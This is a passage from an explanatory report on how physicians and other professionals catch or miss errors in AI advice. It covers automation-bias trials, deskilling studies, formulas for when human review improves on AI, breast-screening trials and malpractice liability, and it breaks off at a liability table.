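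But automation bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Physicians in the first group could get a sound recommendation on every case, while those in the second could get one on only three, so even a physician who ignored every planted error would have had less help. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. It shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better without AI.

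A later trial avoids part of this problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Everyone was offered the same advice, but half also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other was the average rating that three language models gave each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

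Both groups had the same recommendations, which suggests that physicians were missing errors they could have caught if prompted to look. However, the prompt also came from AI. If the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would probably stay green, giving the physician a second reason to accept it. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

### When the mistakes are the model's own

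Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with AI advice in one of three formats. The model's leading diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format.

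| What the radiologist saw | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats made no significant difference. In this experiment, the list of options had the worst results when its first answer was wrong, though it might seem the more cautious design because it leaves the choice to the professional. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so a radiologist is less likely to think of a sixth.

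The right-hand column overstates how often the AI misled radiologists, because they can reach the same wrong diagnosis without help. The formats also differed in which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Among only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is a better way to find out whether the advice changed their minds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and could change each answer after seeing an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. The researchers drew the questions from a pool on which the system was right about 86% of the time. The physicians'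 accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%, and gave it up in the other 17. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring how often professionals catch AI errors that matter, but with only 48 decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

### The older experiments

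Researchers were studying this problem long before chatbots. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias, focusing on clinical decision support. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they documented how often the bias occurs and what makes it more or less likely, and concluded that people who rely too heavily on automated advice may adopt wrong judgments.

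In a widely cited 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

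The suggestions did not come from an AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to suggestions they believe came from one. The loss of help alone cannot explain a fall to 20% accuracy, unless the inexperienced radiologists would nearly always have misread these mammograms on their own.

Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, did compare biased advice with no advice. Their study appears to be the source of the fall in accuracy that Mia Bonta cited in support of AB 1979. They also tested whether explaining the biased model's predictions would help clinicians reject them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The explanations were visual (*AI Consilium*, 2026), unlike Spitzer's written reasoning.

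These errors also happen with ordinary hospital equipment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients were given unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

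### What changes how many errors people catch

Experience helps, at least with mammograms, but the most experienced readers in Dratsch's study still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't solve the problem by having senior staff review the AI's output.

Time pressure may affect the size of the mistakes more than their number. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. In 29, right advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgment. The 7% is a proportion of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's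 errors. The rate stayed roughly the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. This comparison is only descriptive, because the researchers had too little data left for a formal test. It is also weak evidence about the physician with 300 recommendations and two hours, who can't read most of them.

A hospital might ask physicians to reach their own view before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda's study did this on every question and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the clinician did. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones did little. Asking physicians to commit first may therefore reduce the benefit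 of good advice without giving much protection against bad advice.

The order in which professionals receive good and bad advice may matter less than expected. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, reports an experiment in which physicians' willingness to accept a suggestion did not depend on whether earlier ones had been correct.

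Licensing boards favour training as the remedy, since FSMB and North Carolina's engineering board both expect licensees to understand their tools. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training, probably more than most hospitals would provide for one tool, but their scores were still much lower when the AI's advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped a good deal without being enough.

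#### Can the professional check the basis?

The Federation of State Medical Boards' policy on black-box AI and the US device-law exemption for reviewable decision support are both based on the assumption that people can better tell good advice from bad when they can see the reasons for it.

In Chanda's study, physicians judged for each question whether the cited passages supported the AI's answer. When they thought that no passage did, they kept their own correct answer despite wrong advice from the AI in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Acceptance of correct advice also rose from 34% to 77% when the citations seemed to support it. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is right, but a physician who sees it may feel that she has checked the answer.

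It is unclear whether the citations persuaded the physicians. They rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and found the citation convincing afterwards. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The safest conclusion is that showing a source doesn't guarantee that a physician will check the answer against it. A hospital choosing a tool should ask to see how clinicians performed on the cases the tool got wrong, because average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

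#### Rare errors

In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, a higher error rate than any hospital would knowingly accept. Physicians who notice one absurd recommendation may check the rest more carefully than they would if the software had been right for months. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which attributes over-reliance on automation to how people divide limited attention. On that account, busy professionals tend to shift their attention away from a tool that is nearly always right.

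*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of AI for lung pathology under more realistic conditions. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 predictions, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after AI use in 32 observations, and 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 were only 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. If all 12 came from the 120 wrong predictions, as the definition implies, about one wrong prediction in ten caused harm.

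The number of errors that get past a reviewer is *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *n* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. Suppose 1% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the physician catches 65% of the wrong ones, the rate among physicians in Chanda's study who had started with the right answer. Then 35 of the 100 wrong recommendations get through.

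If an upgrade halves the error rate to 0.5% and the physician stays as alert as before, about 18 errors get through. If she comes to trust the better tool and catches only 20% of its errors, 40 get through, more than before the upgrade. The two versions are equally safe if she catches 30%. None of these experiments measured how far vigilance falls as errors become rarer, so we can't tell from them which case is more realistic. A catch rate from a trial in which half the advice was wrong also shouldn't be applied to a tool that is wrong once in a thousand times.

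### Good advice that people reject

Professionals also make mistakes by ignoring the AI. In Chanda's experiment, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right in 171 decisions. The physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of them and rejected it in the other 61. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer in only 17 decisions. Rejecting good advice was therefore the more common mistake, partly because the AI was usually right.

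*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a cluster-randomised trial of software that raised a red alert when a language model judged what the clinician had documented to be incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%.

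The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians. A clinician might have known, without writing it down, that the patient couldn't afford a test or had refused it. The trial also found no difference between its arms in the correct use of antibiotics, so it gave no evidence that the software changed prescribing. But if even half of the panel's criticisms were fair, these clinicians were ignoring many useful warnings.

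This weakens the idea that physicians defer to machines, and it makes the remedy less obvious. Telling physicians to distrust AI would probably reduce commission errors but also lead them to reject more good advice. This gives some support to FSMB's warning against careless disagreement. Patients need physicians who can tell which recommendations to follow, and in the experiment described in "Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging", physicians were better at accepting correct suggestions than at rejecting wrong ones.

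### How far this applies to pharmacists and engineers

The closest result for pharmacy is a study of electronic prescribing, cited in *Black Box Warning*, in which wrong alerts from decision-support software increased prescribing errors overall. A pharmacist who reviews drug interactions on a screen does much the same task and could be misled in the same way.

A pharmacist checking whether a product matches a prescription can find the right answer by opening the original, so approving the wrong inhaler doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. The experiment with Greek teachers may be a better guide to such mistakes than the trials with physicians, since the teachers also had the right answer available. Neither kind of study measures how often pharmacists miss wrong matches, so a board deciding whether a prudent colleague could have made the same mistake would have to rely on its members' experience.

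These experiments all tested clinicians, so they apply to engineers only by analogy. Engineers may find errors easier or harder to catch than clinicians do. An engineer often has days to check a design and can calculate a beam's sag by an independent method, which a dermatologist looking at a rash can't do. But she may also have hundreds of steel members to check, and the physical model behind the software can be wrong in a way that its output doesn't reveal, as at Sleipner. NCEES asks for independent checks and North Carolina asks engineers to be able to reproduce the output, which are both more reliable than counting on engineers to notice errors. Neither rule comes with evidence of how often engineers actually check or reproduce an answer once the software has given them one.

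### Does the skill survive?

The AMA's "qualified human" must be able to provide the same service without AI. A physician who meets this requirement when the hospital installs the software might not meet it later if she seldom practises the work the software does.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a physician examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 physicians and surgeons had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

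Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). More of the patients in the second period were men, who have more adenomas, so that change alone would have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Less searching would lead to omission errors, which most of the trials with wrong advice don't test.

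Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists were busier and the patients may have been different. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction, though the difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would produce the same pattern. The average number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

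Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned that factors other than AI might explain the result, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but, in a reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and focus on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

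A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
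|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found significantly more polyps with AI. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, so the trial found no clear evidence that the AI had taught them anything lasting or weakened their skill. It doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced endoscopists also did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial used a different AI product from the Polish study and had no parallel group that worked without AI throughout.

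There is one study on each side, and Mori is an author of both, so a licensing board would have little basis for assuming that AI ruins experienced clinicians' skills. A hospital can still measure its own staff with the AI off, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest, at modest cost. If their detection rate fell, the hospital would know that its reviewers were becoming less able to do the work they were supposed to check.

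## Does a human final decision improve on the AI's own?

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's errors can still make the results worse, because she will also overrule some of its correct answers. The safety argument for giving a professional the final say assumes that she catches more errors than she introduces.

### The break-even point

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct answers. The final error rate is:

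*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces the error rate only if the total is less than *e*, which requires:

*f* < *ec*/(1 − *e*)

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a professional corrects 40% of its errors, her final decisions will be more accurate than the AI's own only if she changes fewer than about 2.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and she still corrects 40% of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.4%.

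| AI's error rate | Errors in 10,000 answers | Errors she corrects (40%) | Correct answers she can spoil before review stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 1 in 10 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 1 in 48 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 1 in 248 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 1 in 2,500 |

A more accurate AI is harder for a human reviewer to improve on because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. The reviewer also has to replace an error with the right answer, not just notice it. A physician who sees that 50 milligrams is too much but orders 20 for a patient who needs 5 has still ordered the wrong dose.

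A reviewer affects only the AI answers she changes, so review helps only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. To check whether it helps, a hospital could ask independent experts to judge only the changed answers, which is much cheaper than judging every answer.

The physicians in the dermatology experiment described earlier would have failed this test. They rejected good advice about twice as often as they resisted bad advice, so they would have scored higher by following the AI every time. Utah's reviewers may have failed it too, since a second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the renewals the reviewers had questioned. But asking for more information about a renewal is a milder step than refusing it.

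The formula assumes all errors are equally harmful. If the errors she corrects are on average *k* times as harmful as the ones she adds, the limit on *f* is multiplied by *k*. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and *k* at 20, she could wrongly overrule about 8% of correct answers and still reduce the total harm. A pharmacist who makes some needless calls to prescribers but stops a tenfold overdose is in this position. If the errors she adds are more harmful than the ones she corrects, *k* is below 1 and the limit is lower than in the table.

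### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most licensing boards want.

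People did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers conventionally call small. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

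In two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the hotel reviews, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the different outcomes came from which answers people overruled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

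Few of those experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The results were much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

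The second finding rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair, since luck will sometimes have helped the winner and an employer has to choose between the two before knowing the scores. Participants in both reviews included students and online crowdworkers, so the averages are a poor guide to any one profession.

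### Diagnosis on paper

In a well-known early study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases with ordinary medical resources, and randomly gave some of them GPT-4 as well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

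Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had prompted the model badly, fixed on their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. The size of GPT-4's lead over physicians with ordinary resources is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the scoring covered the factors supporting and opposing each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes more than a busy physician would.

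*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which physicians gained more from GPT-4. The 92 participants worked through five written cases on managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Both trials used a model that is now several generations old, so they are better evidence that physicians can fail to use good advice than of how today's models compare with physicians.

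### Breast screening with fewer human readers

Some of the best evidence from practice comes from breast screening, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same images and answer the same question. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time confirming that women do not have cancer.

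In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI sorted mammograms by risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each of the others. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary double reading among nearly 106,000 randomly assigned women.

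The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial didn't establish that AI reduced the rate, because the difference, which newspapers reported as a 12% fall, has a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. It did show that AI was unlikely to have raised the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set. Screening with AI also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and gave no more false alarms.

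For most women, one radiologist and an AI did at least as well as two radiologists. But a person still read every mammogram, and Gommers told reporters that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI" (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

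*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial in which an AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without a human reader, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. In parallel, all 31,301 women's mammograms had ordinary double reading. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading.

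The strategy also recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% instead of 4.8%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Per 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women. Allegretto wrongly reports that the recall rate met the trial's standard for being no worse.

The extra cancers came from the third of the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, because no cancer is detected in a mammogram that the AI clears. The trial therefore shows that combining automatic clearing with AI-supported reading found more cancers than double reading did, but not that clearing the low-risk mammograms automatically was better than having one radiologist read them.

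The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to testing what a radiologist adds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%, but these ratios leave out false alarms, which would count against the radiologist in the formula.

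Two other studies gave radiologists AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers one of them, AI-STREAM, a South Korean study in a programme that uses one reader per mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the other, Germany's PRAIM, which included 463,094 women but did not assign them at random.

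| Study | Human readers in the AI group | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One or two, depending on the AI's risk score | 6.4 and 5.0 | Same share of healthy women cleared |
| Elías-Cabot's trial, Spain | None for low-risk images, two for the rest | 7.3 and 6.3 | Recalls up by about 15% |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One | 5.7 and 5.0 | No significant change in recalls |
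| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists with AI support | 6.7 and 5.7 | Recalls roughly stable |

The MASAI researchers are now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. They want to know whether AI support prevents false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones, which would show where human readers and AI correct each other. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

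### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Much less evidence of this kind exists for language models. Ambrose Agweyu and colleagues also tracked patients' outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial in which clinicians often ignored red alerts. The clinicians were 103 Kenyan clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half had GPT-4o checking their records as they worked.

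Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI but was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effect of AI ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

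Expert reviewers rated clinicians' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, higher for clinicians who had AI. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so better notes don't necessarily mean better care. An earlier study at the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

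The Kenyan trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the clinical officers' decisions were better or worse than GPT-4o's would have been. Such a group would have been hard to create because the model worked from what the officer had typed. Somebody first had to question the patient, feel the abdomen and decide what to record.

### What the test cases leave out

In a written case, someone has usually gathered the important facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, and the researchers know the answer. A real patient may forget to mention a drug or describe the wrong symptom first. The AI's error rate is therefore likely to be higher in practice than in a test, and a physician may catch more of its errors because she has seen the patient. Both differences make her review more valuable than it appears in trials with written cases.

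Sometimes the AI answers the wrong question. A patient may ask for stronger sleeping tablets when a physician in the room can see his bruises and suspect that he is afraid to go home. A client may ask an engineer to size a new beam when the wall that will carry it is cracked. An AI can answer either request correctly and still miss the real problem. Accuracy tests seldom measure this because the researchers choose the questions.

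Gathering facts doesn't by itself justify giving the professional the final say, though. A physician could examine the patient, enter what she found and let the AI choose the drug. Her final decision can improve on the AI's only if she knows something she didn't enter or can recognise a mistake in its answer. A radiologist reading a mammogram, or a pharmacist checking a sterile drug from a photograph, often has no information that the AI lacks.

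### Should authority depend on the task?

On one reading of this evidence, a single rule for a whole profession makes little sense. The law could give AI the final decision on tasks where AI alone outperforms professionals who use it and those professionals have no extra information, and leave the final decision to people on other tasks. Wisconsin's pharmacy board already divides work this way when it lets a machine verify a package but not decide whether the drug suits the patient.

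Low-risk mammograms are a natural candidate for reading by AI alone. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, suggests that the European Union's AI Act might allow this, depending on how "overseen" is defined. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that in a separate Norwegian study of past examinations, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

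Suppose an AI clears 7,000 of 10,000 mammograms and misses two cancers among them. A radiologist who reads all 7,000 finds one of the two and needlessly recalls 1% of the healthy women, or about 70. Her review adds far more errors than it removes, but a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall. Ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial produced about three needless recalls for each cancer found. At 70 needless recalls for one cancer, a screening programme could reasonably decide that her time would do more good elsewhere.

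The AI itself decides which cases are low-risk, so if it misses a cancer because the tumour looks unusual, it may also score the image as safe and keep it from the radiologist who could have noticed. A programme that gives AI this authority should have people read a random sample of the cleared images, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. But even a sample of a few thousand would contain very few missed cancers.

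### Rare errors that kill

The opposing reading is that average accuracy is the wrong measure when a few errors are fatal. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 prescribing decisions and gets 100 wrong, five of them fatally. A physician corrects 40 of the 100, including four of the fatal ones, because a huge overdose is easier to notice than a slightly poor choice of drug. She also wrongly overrules 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions, but none of those mistakes is fatal.

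| Errors in 10,000 decisions | AI alone | With the physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 5 | 1 |
| Not fatal | 95 | 158 |
| Total | 100 | 159 |

Almost anyone would prefer to have the physician, who makes 59 more errors overall than the AI but saves four lives. The AI should decide alone only if average accuracy is the measure.

This argument depends on her mistakes being milder than the ones she catches. If 5% of her 99 wrong overrulings were fatal, the same proportion as among the AI's errors, she would cause about five deaths while preventing four. A physician who stops a blood thinner because the dose looks high can cause a fatal stroke. The argument would also fail if she missed the rare fatal errors because hundreds of correct recommendations had made her less attentive.

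Trials seldom show which of these is true. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they had. A trial can easily find that an AI and a physician are equally accurate on average, yet be too small to show that one of them causes more deaths. This uncertainty applies to the physician's decisions as much as the AI's, so it isn't automatically a reason to prefer the physician's.

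Where a mistake could be fatal, a hospital can ask for a second opinion whenever the physician and the AI disagree. A British study of breast screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a similar process. When the ordinary human readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed the case and made the decision.

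In the prescribing example, suppose a second physician reviews each overruling and upholds 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The two physicians would correct 32 errors and add about 20, leaving 88 errors instead of the AI's 100. They would still stop about three of the five fatal errors, and the second physician would review only about 140 of the 10,000 decisions.

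## How malpractice law treats following or overruling AI

A patient who sues over a decision that involved AI has to prove the same four things as in any other malpractice case: the physician owed her a duty of care, the physician breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury led to losses money can compensate. Each has to be more likely than not. The court doesn't compare the physician's average accuracy with the software's. A physician can therefore lose over one careless order despite usually doing better than the AI, and isn't negligent merely for usually doing worse.

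The duty of care is seldom disputed once treatment has begun, but causation can be harder to prove. A family may prove that a radiologist carelessly ignored an AI's warning about a tumour and still lose the case because nobody could have treated the tumour.

Most of the argument is about breach, which depends on the standard of care. In the United States, each side hires expert witnesses to describe what competent physicians do, and a lay jury chooses between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Most American claims settle before trial, but the amount depends partly on what the lawyers think a jury would do.

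### How a board's rule reaches the jury

Boards write their rules for disciplinary cases, but a patient's lawyer can also use them in a malpractice suit. An expert witness might tell the jury that competent physicians check an AI's recommendation before signing it, and cite the medical board's guideline in support. The defence can respond by pointing to the guideline's limits. North Carolina's board, for instance, says its position statements create no new standard.

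Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute, or in many states a regulation, counts as a breach of duty in itself if the rule exists to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. She must still prove that the violation caused her injury. States differ on how conclusive the violation is. Under California's Evidence Code, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, while some other states treat it only as evidence.

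Suppose the Wisconsin hospital pharmacy sends out a wrong drug after upgrading its verification machine without repeating the 2,500-item test. In a state that applies the doctrine to regulations, the injured patient would have a good argument, because the test exists to catch machines that approve wrong drugs. But she would have to show that the test, which tolerates a few errors, would have revealed the fault.

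In a malpractice suit, rules about who may do the work help patients less than rules about how to do it. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no medical licence treated a woman who became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, so she had to show that his treatment fell short of a qualified practitioner's. New York later changed this by statute for unlicensed medicine. Where the older reasoning survives, a patient who proved that a clinic's AI had performed a function the law reserves for licensees would still have to prove that the AI did it badly.

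### Why unusual advice is risky to follow

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how ordinary malpractice law would probably treat a physician in eight situations. They assumed that a physician who rejects advice to give the standard treatment gives an unusual one, and that a physician who rejects advice to give an unusual treatment gives the standard one.

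| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician | Patient | Physician's likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows it | Recovers | None |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects it | Injured | Liable |
| Standard care | No | Follows it | Injured | None |
| Standard care | No | Rejects it | Recovers | None |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows it | Recovers | None |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects it | Injured | None |
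| Unusual care | No | Follows it | Injured | Liable |
| Unusual care | No | Rejects it | Recovers | None |

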